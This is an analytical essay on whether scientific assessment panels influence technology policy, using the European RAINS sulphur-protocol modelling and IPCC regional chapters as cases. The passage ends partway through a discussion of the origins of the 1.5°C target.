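# Whether regional scientific assessment panels have changed technology policy

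## What assessment panels do and how their influence can be measured

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, carried out by a panel of many experts to inform decision-makers. The best-known assessments concern climate change and the loss of species, but governments have also asked for them on air pollution, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some panels are permanent, while others write one report and disband. Most of the famous ones cover the whole world, and a smaller number serve a single region such as Europe or Africa. Demand for them is high. Dunton (2026) notes in *Designing Science-Policy Interfaces across Challenges and Fields* that in 2025 alone the United Nations created new panels for AI and for chemicals, waste and pollution. Few people have checked whether such panels change what governments do.

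Governments commissioned scientific assessments before the term was in use. Between 1889 and 1896, a British Royal Commission held 136 meetings and heard 187 witnesses on the case for and against vaccination. In a 500-page report, its members recommended the smallpox vaccine and asked the state to stop punishing people who refused it. Maas, Kok and Lucas (2020) describe the commission in *Keeping global environmental assessments fit for purpose* and note that having more than a dozen members was unusual at the time. Experts who write a large assessment today work through thousands of sources and receive tens of thousands of comments on their drafts, and the rules generally require them to answer every comment.

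### From mandate to summary

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it "publicly available" so that decision-makers can use it. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part and who issued the result. "Publicly available" excludes private notes to ministers. The definition allows new research, but most panels review published work and collect no data of their own.

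A panel's mandate may come from the member governments of a treaty, a UN body or a regional organisation. The sponsors then decide which questions the panel will answer, a step called scoping. The panel recruits authors, usually trying to balance disciplines, countries and sexes, and the authors draft chapters. Outside experts review the drafts, and in many assessments governments do too. The authors condense the full report into a summary for policymakers, which the panel then has to get people to read. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, governments first approve this summary line by line.

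Scholars disagree about the value of line-by-line approval. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes how it makes governments active participants and gives them a sense of ownership over the text. According to a University of Eastern Finland blog, however, the negotiation often softens the language and removes statements altogether.

Panels also differ in who controls them. Kohler (2022), in *Science-Policy Interfaces*, distinguishes panels whose agenda is set by the parties to a treaty from stand-alone panels with their own governing bodies. Control matters a good deal for a region because a regional panel takes its questions from the region, while a regional chapter in a global assessment has to follow a plan drawn up for everybody. West African ministers can ask a regional panel whether a particular seed suits their farmers, but an Africa chapter can address that question only if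 the global outline has room for it.

Some global bodies publish whole regional reports, which fall somewhere in between. Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021) argue in *Effectively empowering* that these reports still tend to be only inputs to a global synthesis or products derived from one. They also argue that global assessments in general connect poorly with the national and local advisers who could use them.

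### Four levels of influence and three tests of cause

A technology policy outcome is a public decision to allow, ban, fund, buy, require or regulate a technology, or a failure to carry out such a decision. An act of parliament ending the penalties would be an outcome, but the vaccination commissioners' advice was not. The definition includes failures because they also affect how people use a technology. If a government passes a rule on crop spraying but never hires an inspector, its inaction affects how farmers spray, and the statute book does not record it.

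An assessment can get more or less far towards such an outcome. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Officials, legislators or courts cite the report.
2. The report changes which options they discuss.
3. Its findings enter a formal decision, such as a law, a budget or a licence.
4. The authorities carry that decision out.

These levels measure how far a report travelled. Judging whether it made a difference also requires asking whether the assessment came before the decision, whether the documents behind the decision draw on it, and whether another explanation fits equally well. Clark and colleagues began with much the same standard when they looked for governments acting differently "than they would have otherwise". Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part, because no one can observe what a government would have done without the assessment.

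A hypothetical case illustrates the levels. A foreign mussel is clogging power station water intakes in four countries that share an inland sea, and their governments ask thirty scientists to review the research. In 2021 the panel reports that the mussels arrive in ships' ballast water, and that onboard ultraviolet units kill nearly all the larvae above a certain dose. A fisheries ministry cites the report in a footnote, which is level one. Ministers had argued only about who should pay for scraping the intakes, but now they also compare treatment units with a ban on emptying ballast tanks near the coast, which is level two. In 2023 the four governments require every ship to carry a unit that delivers the panel's dose, which is level three. By 2026 three of the countries inspect ships, which is level four. The fourth has bought no testing equipment and remains at level three.

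The panel's report explains the dose set in the rule, but the rule itself probably exists because of the region's largest trading partner. The dates are consistent with the panel's influence, and the explanatory memorandum takes the dose straight from its report. In 2022, however, the trading partner announced that it would turn away any ship without a treatment unit, so shipowners would have had to install the units even without the rule.

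### Deciding, understanding and justifying

Researchers distinguish three ways of using the same report. Instrumental use informs a decision directly, as when an official copies the ultraviolet dose into a regulation. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem, as when ministers who had seen a maintenance problem come to see a shipping problem, whether or not they ever pass a rule. Symbolic (or strategic) use justifies a choice already made, as when a minister who promised a contract to a local manufacturer in 2020 cites the report in parliament in 2022. Wyborn, Louder and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impacts of Research Synthesis*, add two effects that depend less on a report's content: the networks that form around an assessment and the skills people gain while working on it.

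Justification causes the most trouble in measuring influence. A report can reach level three and be quoted throughout a bill without changing policy, if the minister used it only to defend an existing position. Dates and drafts show whether the minister held that position before the panel reported.

An assessment can change policy even when it only justifies an idea that came from elsewhere. Maas, Kok and Lucas observe that assessments rarely contain new policy instruments and more often lend credibility to existing ones. A ministry that has wanted a measure for years, but lacked the courage or the votes to pass it, may succeed once an independent panel has backed it.

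### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The most common explanation of why some assessments have more influence than others comes from the research programme behind Clark and colleagues' book. The researchers concluded that an assessment's intended users must see it as salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it answers a question they have, credible if the science is sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. Users judge all three for themselves, so a report that seems legitimate in Brussels may seem high-handed in Delhi. One chapter of the book examines why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in richer countries.

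Clark and colleagues suspected that an assessment needs a minimum of salience, credibility and legitimacy to have influence, and that even this does not guarantee it. They also noticed that procedures meant to strengthen one of these qualities often weaken another, a problem that Cash, Clark and colleagues examine in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. For example, choosing the most accomplished specialists as authors makes a report credible, but a government may more readily believe a less eminent scientist whom it knows and trusts.

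Participants at a workshop of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research thought that close state involvement can make a panel more credible and legitimate but also slower, according to the centre's *Designing Next-Generation Science-Policy Interfaces* (2025). The architects of the UN's new AI panel chose independence so that it could move quickly, whereas the UN's desertification convention has policymakers work alongside the scientists. The participants thought each design suited its subject.

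A regional panel should do well on salience, because it can take up local questions, and on legitimacy, because its members come from the countries that will read the report. Legitimacy is a weakness of global panels, where Maas, Kok and Lucas found European authors over-represented and African and Latin American ones scarce. Credibility may be harder for a regional panel because it draws on a smaller pool of specialists, which may be very small for some technologies.

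### What researchers have measured

Alcamo (2017) points out in *Evaluating the impacts of global environmental assessments* that there is no agreed way to compare how assessments perform. Maas, Kok and Lucas think impact can't be measured directly and quantitatively, because an assessment only enables other people to act, and they may not be the people the panel had in mind. For instance, a Dutch court used an IPCC report to set a binding emissions target for the Dutch government. Most researchers have therefore asked people about the influence of assessments instead.

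The broadest attempt of this kind to include regional assessments is Schreiner (2020), *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific assessments at the knowledge-policy interface*, a doctoral thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand. Schreiner studied two global, two regional and two national assessments, combining a systematic review of 162 works with 674 survey responses, 43 interviews and his own experience of working on assessments. He judged the six on credibility, relevance and legitimacy and found good evidence that assessments are effective. He reports that they bring disciplines together transparently, earn a high degree of trust from stakeholders, and produce outputs that policymakers "generally find useful". The weaknesses he identified were poor budgeting of money and staff, fatigue among people repeatedly asked to contribute, too little use of knowledge from outside universities,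 and weak public communication.

This is encouraging, but "effective" here means that an assessment had the qualities that are supposed to produce influence. If Clark and colleagues are right that those qualities are necessary but not sufficient, an assessment could score well on all of them and still change no decisions. For example, a policymaker may find a report useful for preparing a speech rather than for making a decision. Schreiner's evidence therefore bears on whether panels do their job well, but hardly at all on levels three and four. Two regional cases are also too few to show whether regional panels do better or worse than global ones.

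In *Global environmental assessments*, Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017) examined how assessments could affect policy. They drew on the perceptions of people who had taken part in the UN's fifth Global Environment Outlook or the part of the IPCC's fifth report on cutting emissions. Participants reported that assessments drew policy actors into the discussion and kept them there, and laid scientific foundations for negotiations between governments. They also described learning things that they took home and translated for their own ministries. In their experience, renewed awareness of a problem gave people inside and outside government arguments for challenging or strengthening existing policy, and researchers became better at producing work that others could use.

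Nearly all of this happens at level two. It is a plausible account of how influence might begin, but it comes from people with a stake in showing that it did. Wyborn and colleagues' study has the same limitation, as they acknowledge. In their ten cases, synthesis projects changed how people understood problems and contributed to changes in policy, but the reports of impact came from people who had produced the work, and the team treats its findings as hypotheses. *Barriers in the science-policy-practice interface*, an analysis of 20 assessments, is less encouraging. Decision-makers typically made too little use of the available research, and researchers typically produced too little that anyone could use directly.

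Counting citations avoids relying on self-reports. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) used Overton, a database of documents written by or for policymakers. Among roughly 800,000 documents that cite research or have citation links to one another, it found 10,846 on climate change. Think tanks and international organisations published more of these than expected from their overall output, and governments published fewer. The number of climate change documents peaked around the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

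A "policy citation" can be one scientist citing another, or an opponent looking for a useful quotation. Overton counts assessments as policy documents, so the source that cited the most papers was the IPCC itself, with 54,251. The Heartland Institute, which a public database lists among organisations alleged to spread climate disinformation, ranked ninth with 12,914.

A deeper problem, which Bornmann and colleagues raise themselves, is that documents may contain fewer citations the closer they are to a decision. They describe a chain from the assessment through policy briefs and government reports to legislation, where the final legal text usually cites nothing. Level one is therefore the easiest to count and the least informative. Anyone applying the second test of cause has to read the impact statements, committee papers and drafts that came before a law, since the law itself probably won't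 cite the assessment.

Coverage is also a problem, because Overton holds only part of what governments keep in their archives and leaves out mainland China. If a region's ministries put little online, such a database would make it look as though their officials never read any science, even if they did.

*Reflecting on Science Uptake in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a short policy memo from the United Nations University, calls the uptake of science in treaties "uneven, contested and poorly defined". Panels such as the IPCC and IPBES produce a great deal of evidence, but there is often no defined procedure for bringing it into a treaty, and no agenda item obliges anyone to respond. Political interests and differing ideas of what counts as knowledge also influence which evidence is used. The memo argues for regular, deliberate mechanisms to connect panels with treaty negotiators. Measuring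 a panel's influence on technology policy therefore involves checking whether there was a procedure for considering its report.

### Do interests decide anyway?

Sceptics argue that governments know what they want before any panel meets, whether that is to protect an industry, satisfy voters or keep up with a rival. In this view, governments commission an assessment when they expect its findings to suit them or when they need to delay a decision, and they quote it once they have decided.

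Clark and colleagues describe a version of this argument from the study of international relations. In this version, national policymakers discount information from other governments because they believe those governments release it to gain an advantage. Weak states have particular reason to see an international assessment as a tool of strong states. Where security or economic growth is at stake, science from abroad will have little effect of its own. Climate policy broadly fits this pattern. Wyborn and colleagues note that growing scientific certainty has not led straightforwardly to action. *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, in Green European Journal, attributes the IPCC's difficulties less to missing information than to disagreement over how to interpret findings and turn them into policy.

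The argument is strong because it also explains the apparent successes. When a decision follows an assessment and quotes it at length, the assessment may have influenced the decision, or ministers may have ordered the report to have something to quote. The first two tests of cause cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the conclusion depends entirely on the third.

The reply is that governments often do not know what they want. A ministry cannot favour a treatment unit it has never heard of, or work out its interest in a problem that nobody has described. According to Clark and colleagues, international relations scholars themselves accept that states are more open to new information when the problem is complex and their welfare depends on what other states do. The discovery of the ozone hole was one such case. On this view, an assessment changes which options governments can consider,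 and governments then choose among them according to their interests. Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues go somewhat further in *A road map for global environmental assessments*, where they say that assessments have prompted international negotiations and sometimes shaped them.

In a case from Clark and colleagues' volume, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii, but they contributed, in varying degrees, to long-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue. Someone looking only for new regulations would have concluded that the projections had failed in both states.

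Claims that panels have a diffuse influence can become impossible to refute. Maas, Montana and colleagues cite a long-term study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, whose influence ranged from the rapid adoption of its recommendations to an "atmospheric" effect that no one could separate from other influences. An effect of the second kind is weak evidence that a panel changed policy, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt it.

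A panel's influence is easier to judge in decisions about technology than in most others, because it is possible to date when each option first appeared. If a device, a threshold or a ban appears in ministry papers only after a panel has reported, and neither industry nor a foreign government was already pressing for it, that is evidence against the sceptics' view. If the list of options is the same before and after the report, the sceptics are probably right about that case.

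If governments distrust assessments because foreigners wrote them, as the sceptics argue, a panel of the region's own scientists should meet less resistance. But it would reduce only the resistance that comes from this distrust. Where neighbouring countries stand to gain or lose very different amounts from a technology, the argument from interests still applies in full, whoever wrote the report.

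## European air pollution science and the sulphur agreements

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres before it comes down as acid rain. The rain kills fish and strips nutrients from forest soils. In 1979 the governments of Europe and North America signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution to address the problem together. The convention set no numerical targets. These came in later protocols, which add specific duties to a treaty and bind only the states that ratify them. The first sulphur protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, required every country to make the same percentage cut. The second, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own target, and negotiators started from the results of a computer model.

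The scientists behind the model reviewed published research, measured air pollution and did the calculations, so they were closer to a permanent technical service than to a panel that writes reports. Governments still used their work as they would use an assessment.

### From a newspaper article to a monitoring network

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that rain and lakes were becoming more acidic, and linked this to Europe's growing sulphur emissions. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that other governments' delegates at the OECD, the organisation of rich industrial countries, at first thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

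Eleven countries then joined a project to measure how much sulphur crossed borders in Western Europe. The researchers drew up "blame matrices", tables showing how much of the sulphur landing in each country came from each of the others. They concluded in 1977 that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. That year a permanent network, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), took over the work. Governments wrote EMEP into the 1979 convention and in 1984 signed a protocol to finance it through compulsory contributions.

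The science came before the sulphur agreements. Sweden stood to benefit from the finding that sulphur pollution crossed borders, but countries upwind had reason to reject it, and several stayed sceptical until the measurements of the 1970s were in.

Alarm about forests gave governments a further push towards actual cuts. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests, and newspapers published many photographs of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated", and researchers never established that acid rain was the only cause of the damage, but attitudes changed across Europe. A group of willing governments formed a club to cut emissions by 30%, and this target became the basis of the Helsinki Protocol. The treaty text, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985), obliges each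 party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crosses its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Governments took this step without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. The club had pledged 30% without deriving it from how much pollution lakes and forests could tolerate.

### How RAINS produced a target

The RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) model changed this. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, began building it in 1983. Scientific organisations on both sides of the Iron Curtain funded IIASA. In *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, Hordijk and Amann (2007), who both led the work on RAINS, think this shared funding mattered a great deal, because governments would have distrusted a model built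 only by Swedes or only by Russians.

Schopp, Amann and colleagues (1999), in *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies*, describe the parts of the model, which for sulphur fit together in four steps:

1. **Emissions.** The model estimates each country's emissions from the fuel it burns and the controls it has in place. The version of the late 1990s covered 45 regions, six economic sectors and 21 categories of fuel use.
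2. **Transport.** Results from EMEP give the share of each country's emissions that lands on each square of a map of Europe. For sulphur the relationship is close to linear, so if a country halves its emissions, it roughly halves what it deposits on its neighbours.
3. **Critical loads.** A critical load is the amount of pollution an ecosystem can take over the long term without significant harm, as far as anyone knows. Soils from limestone neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while granite soils have low ones. A centre in the Netherlands compiled the maps.
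4. **Costs.** For each country the model holds a list of ways to cut emissions, such as low-sulphur fuel or equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's waste gases, with what each would cost there.

A user can start from a policy and ask how many ecosystems it would protect. A user can also start from the protection and ask for the cheapest set of cuts that achieves it. In simplified form, the second calculation is:

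minimise C₁(E₁) + C₂(E₂) + … + Cₙ(Eₙ)

subject to a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + aₙⱼEₙ ≤ Tⱼ for every square j

Eᵢ is country i's emissions, Cᵢ is the cost of reducing them to that level, aᵢⱼ is the share of them that lands on square j, and Tⱼ is the most that square j may receive. The calculation does not require equal percentage cuts.

A made-up example with two countries shows why that saves money. A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Half of A's emissions and a quarter of B's fall on one district of sensitive lakes, which receives 75,000 tonnes but can tolerate only 30,000. Each country can remove its first 30,000 tonnes for €300 a tonne by buying cleaner coal. After that it has to fit scrubbers, at €1,000 a tonne.

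A 60% cut in both countries would reduce deposition in the lakes to exactly 30,000 tonnes. The cheapest plan instead uses the measures that cost least per tonne kept out of the lakes. Cleaner coal costs €600 per tonne kept out in A, where half of all emissions reach the lakes, and €1,200 in B. Scrubbers cost €2,000 in A and €4,000 in B. So both countries buy cleaner coal, and only A fits scrubbers.

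| | Equal cuts | Cheapest cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60,000 tonnes, €39 million | 75,000 tonnes, €54 million |
| Country B | 60,000 tonnes, €39 million | 30,000 tonnes, €9 million |
| Sulphur reaching the lakes | 30,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Total cost per year | €78 million | €63 million |

The lakes get the same protection for €15 million less in total, but A pays €15 million more than it would under equal cuts, and the model does not address whether B should compensate A. Hordijk and Amann report that negotiators found this hard to accept. Equal cuts look fair, and unequal ones can put one country's industry at a disadvantage.

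### From the model to the Oslo and Gothenburg protocols

In 1988 the convention's governing body committed governments to basing the next negotiations on critical loads, which scientists had not yet calculated, and asked every party to map its own.

According to Hordijk and Amann, the negotiators originally planned a uniform cut of 60% for Oslo. After seeing sample runs of the RAINS model, they concluded that targeted cuts would protect more and cost several billion euros less a year. In 1992 they asked IIASA for a range of scenarios. In one of these, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor alterations, that scenario became the basis of the protocol.

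The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) supports Hordijk and Amann's high opinion of their model, although they are judging their own work. It defines critical loads, lists them in an annex, and obliges the parties to arrange regular updates of the "internationally optimized allocations of emission reductions" that such models produce. The benchmark is closing at least 60% of the gap between the sulphur deposited in 1990 and the critical load. If a forest received 10 units and could tolerate 5, closing 60% of the gap would reduce the deposit to 7.

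Article 8 also suggests that politics overrode the model for some governments. It requires any party whose ceiling does not match its optimised share to "make every effort" to take on a revised one, which would have been unnecessary if every government had accepted the model's figure.

The option under negotiation changed after the scientists did their work, and the treaty names the method, which is strong evidence that the science influenced a formal decision. The model's influence on the rules for particular technologies is less clear. Under the Oslo Protocol, new combustion plants with a thermal input of at least 50 megawatts had to keep the sulphur dioxide in their waste gases below fixed limits. Existing plants above 500 megawatts had until July 2004 to meet the same limits, as far as they could without excessive cost, or to achieve an equivalent result. Parties also had to limit the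 sulphur in gas oil, a group of fuels that includes heating oil and diesel. The United States and Canada, which had their own agreement, were exempt.

These limits do not depend on how sensitive lakes are, so RAINS influenced them less than it influenced the national ceilings. The ceilings let each government choose between scrubbers, cleaner fuel and closing plants. The model therefore had more effect on how much control equipment a country needed than on which equipment it bought.

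The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the approach to sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds (vapours from fuels and solvents). These pollutants contribute in different combinations to acid rain, ground-level ozone and the over-fertilising of soils and water, so a country that tackled them one at a time would pay for some of the same improvements twice. IIASA enlarged RAINS to handle them together, and negotiators again used its calculations to work out national ceilings. A European Union directive set parallel ceilings in 2001. When governments revised the protocol in 2012, they added fine particles because their main concern by then was human health.

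### Did the protocols cut emissions?

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak between 1980 and 1990, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. The fall alone is weak evidence that the protocols reduced emissions. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, point out that most countries' emissions were already falling in the early 1980s, when talks on the Helsinki Protocol began. Countries also choose whether to ratify, and those that expect to meet a target anyway have the least reason to refuse.

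In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) tried to account for self-selection among the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol. They found that these countries cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect".

Aakvik and Tjøtta used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to compare changes in emissions between countries that ratified the sulphur protocols and countries that did not. In their 2007 draft, they estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3% a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4%. To see how easily chance could produce such numbers, they assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to countries at random. The estimates passed some versions of this test and failed others. In the published article (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2011), they allowed each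 country's emissions to follow a separate curved trend and found no significant effect of either protocol.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that studies like these were bound to find little effect. If a study gives each country its own trend, that trend can absorb the fall in emissions that the protocol caused. And if the comparison countries are also European, they may have picked up cleaner technology from their neighbours, which would make the protocol's effect look smaller than it was. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol, some of them outside Europe, whose earlier emissions had followed much the same path. The Helsinki countries emitted 23% less sulphur dioxide than their synthetic counterparts in 1985 and 22% less in 1990.

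The result depends on the choice of 1980 as the starting year. When Isaksen started from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen prefers 1980 because it was the protocol's base year and governments may have begun cutting emissions in anticipation. That is reasonable, but Isaksen also concedes that countries whose emissions were falling may simply have been more inclined to ratify.

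Almost all of the gap emerged between 1980 and 1985, before the Helsinki Protocol opened for signature and when work on RAINS had barely begun. If the effect is real, it came from the convention and the earlier scientific evidence that sulphur crosses borders, not from the RAINS model.

The Oslo protocol is the one that would test the model, but there is less evidence about its effect. Isaksen did not estimate it. Among the studies Isaksen reviews, Naughton (2010) found no effect, and Finus and Tjøtta (2003) calculated that the Oslo targets were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest, taking the others' emissions as given. If this is right, the negotiators mostly agreed to cuts that countries would have made anyway. The billions that RAINS saved would then also be partly hypothetical, because they are measured against a uniform 60% cut that some governments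 might never have carried out.

Sulphur emissions also fell for other reasons. A country that replaces coal with gas or nuclear power emits less sulphur whether or not it has signed an agreement, and Hordijk and Amann count changes in the energy mix separately from the sulphur that add-on equipment removed. Grennfelt and colleagues report that emissions in Eastern Europe fell substantially only after communist rule and much of heavy industry collapsed around 1990. This collapse explains part of the fall across Europe, but not Isaksen's result, which excludes Germany, Poland, the former Soviet Union and other countries that the upheaval hit hardest.

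Of the other explanations for the emission cuts, European Union law is the hardest to separate from the protocols. EU directives on fuel quality and large combustion plants applied to many of the same power stations, and the European Commission can take a government to court over them. When the EU approved the Oslo Protocol, it declared that its members must meet both the protocol's ceilings and the relevant Community legislation, according to the United Nations treaty record. But EU policy also drew on the same science. IIASA's calculations informed both the EU's 2005 air pollution strategy and the Gothenburg ceilings, so cuts made under EU law may also be partly due to IIASA's modelling.

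RAINS very probably changed how European governments divided the work of cutting sulphur. Whether it made the total cut larger is an open question, and the statistical evidence leans towards a modest effect at most.

### The Gothenburg revision in 2026

Governments decided in 2023 to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again, and they have not finished. In December 2025 they agreed on the overall aim of halving damage to health and ecosystems across the region by 2040, compared with 2015. The environmental group AirClim, in its report *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, expects no agreement before the end of 2027 and possibly not until 2028. Slides from TFEIP, the convention's task force on emission inventories, give December 2028 as a possible end date. The governing body next meets on 7–10 December 2026.

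The parties now bargain partly over how the calculation is set up. They have agreed to assume a static population, which ignores ageing and, in AirClim's view, will probably leave the EU with modest new commitments. They have not settled whether "halving" refers to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. The stricter reading would require much deeper cuts in ammonia, most of which comes from farming. A government can get a lenient target by arguing over such definitions without disputing the science.

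### Money, regulators and a treaty waiting for numbers

The scientists had unusually good conditions for influencing policy. The governments they advised had already signed a convention, paid for the monitoring and promised to negotiate on the basis of critical loads, so there was already a process for using new results. Most of those governments could also afford scrubbers and had officials who could inspect power stations.

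The same science had less effect in countries that were short of money. Several Eastern European states signed the Helsinki Protocol and then made very slow progress during the 1980s. The Oslo Protocol acknowledges that sulphur controls would be a heavy burden for countries moving to a market economy. Poland, Russia and Ukraine signed but never ratified it, although Ukraine's Donetsk basin had some of the worst pollution in Europe. Bulgaria ratified it in 2005 and gave itself up to nine more years to cut the sulphur in its gas oil.

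It also helped that the sulphur came largely from power stations and factories inside the members' own borders, so a government could order its own plants to change without asking a foreign company or state. Ammonia also comes from within those borders, but from a great many farms. Schopp and colleagues calculated that the laws in force in the late 1990s would cut Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% between 1990 and 2010, and its ammonia emissions by 16%.

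## IPCC regional chapters and climate technology policy

Unlike RAINS, which gave European negotiators a sulphur ceiling for each country, the IPCC gives governments no national emissions ceilings. Its authors review published research on climate change for 195 member states, and under its rules reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". Some of their work covers individual regions, so the IPCC provides a long record of a global panel trying to serve particular places.

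The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III mitigation (cutting emissions). Each round of reports takes five to seven years. In the sixth, which ended in 2023, authors reviewed more than 66,000 articles and wrote over 8,000 pages, according to *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025).

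*The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES* (Compagnon and Cramer, 2016) describes how member governments elect the chair, agree on the outline of each report and finally approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the long chapters without negotiating each sentence. The US and British governments of the 1980s wanted this control because they distrusted the UN Environment Programme. Some US officials also hoped that an assessment would postpone action until the science was firmer, while other supporters of the IPCC hoped it would counterbalance business lobbies.

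According to an IPCC review document, government approval generally makes the summary clearer and more consistent with the chapters. Approval also makes it hard to issue simpler versions for particular audiences, because some member states might not support them. A ministry that wants a plain guide to its own region therefore has to get one elsewhere. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) treats governments' written comments on draft summaries as attempts to gain influence that follow national interests. Comparisons between groups of countries are especially sensitive. In 2014 some governments objected to figures in the mitigation summary that sorted emissions by countries' income, and the panel dropped them from the summary but kept them in the full report.

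### What the regional chapters cover

The IPCC added regional detail to its reports gradually. According to a document from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, the IPCC gave regions more attention in its 2001 report than in earlier ones. For the fifth report, Working Group II published a whole volume on regions in 2014, with chapters on Africa, Europe, Asia, Australasia, North America, Central and South America, the polar regions, small islands and the ocean. The group's 2022 report had seven regional chapters and covered the polar regions in a shorter paper.

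In 2021, Working Group I added an atlas with an online tool that shows what models project for a chosen region, variable (such as rainfall) and level of global warming. A planner can use it to see how much heavier a region's wettest days may become, but the results are too coarse for designing one city's storm drains. The atlas fits the IPCC's usual approach, which *Knowing like a global expert organization* describes as building a picture of the whole planet from models and then scaling it down to local impacts.

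The regional chapters cover harm and adaptation at length but offer little guidance on which technology to choose. A government in the Sahel might read in the Africa chapter that heat will shrink its millet harvest, and it could respond by paying for new seed varieties, irrigation pumps or crop insurance. The chapter may review the evidence on each, but the choice also depends on the country's seed prices, water rights and biosafety law, which a chapter on 54 countries can hardly cover. Working Group III covers most technologies for cutting emissions in a separate volume, arranged mainly by sector, such as energy, transport and buildings. An official deciding between a gas plant and a solar farm would start there and find averages for the world or for large groups of countries.

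### Who uses them

National adaptation plans, climate pledges and applications to the Green Climate Fund often quote IPCC projections. These quotations show that a report reached level one. Few studies separate the regional chapters from the rest of the IPCC's output, and the studies that ask officials about its usefulness are small.

Painter (2015), in *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication*, drew on interviews with 30 users of the fifth report, nearly all in Britain and most sympathetic to the IPCC. They valued the science but found the summaries too difficult for policymakers. Painter reported general agreement that some regions, such as Africa and South Asia, needed more targeted reports, and suggested designing one with its users as a trial. He also recommended that the IPCC or an outside body track how governments formally take up the reports, which would have supplied much of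 the evidence missing here.

Painter thought the guides that other organisations derived from the reports had been very successful. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network, for instance, published one on what the fifth report meant for Africa. Under the IPCC's communication strategy, such guides are not IPCC products, so the versions that officials in a region are most likely to read lack the endorsement that makes the original authoritative.

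In a more recent survey, *Science-policy* (2025), Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues wrote to 278 officials who coordinate climate policy for their governments, and 57 replied. The survey covered emission scenarios, the projections behind much of the IPCC's work. Among those who answered the question on familiarity, 16 of 19 officials from high-income countries knew the scenarios reasonably well, compared with 16 of 25 from other countries. Respondents rated the relevance of emission, climate and impact scenarios to international treaties between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, and their relevance to national policy lower. An official from an island in Oceania asked for scenarios "transmittable to a national policy context", which is a request for salience and roughly what regional chapters exist to provide. With so few replies, the figures could easily be off, and officials interested in scenarios were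 probably more likely to answer.

Compagnon and Cramer credit the IPCC with establishing beyond doubt that climate change is real and mostly caused by people, but think it failed to shape policy significantly outside the EU and countries such as Norway. They argue that it offered too little usable knowledge at the scale where policymakers decide. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe a trade-off between knowledge of the global system and knowledge closer to where people live with the effects, and mention regional assessments as one proposed remedy. But Compagnon and Cramer wrote before 2018, when the IPCC published the report with the strongest claim to have changed national law.

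### From the small islands' demand to net-zero laws

Before 2015, climate negotiators mostly aimed to keep global warming below 2°C. The IPCC never recommended a limit, though people often credit it with this one. Pedersen and colleagues trace 2°C to scenario analysis from 1991. Compagnon and Cramer find that it first appeared in politics in a 1996 decision by EU leaders, after which the EU pushed for it until the climate conferences of 2009 and 2010 endorsed it.

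From 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) called for keeping warming well below 1.5°C, mainly because of rising seas and dying coral. Its negotiators could already cite the small islands chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report as an authoritative account of the danger. But they were calling for this limit before the IPCC had set out a route to it. The most ambitious group of scenarios in the 2007 mitigation report levelled off at 2.0–2.4°C. Governments at Copenhagen in 2009 kept to 2°C but promised a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C.

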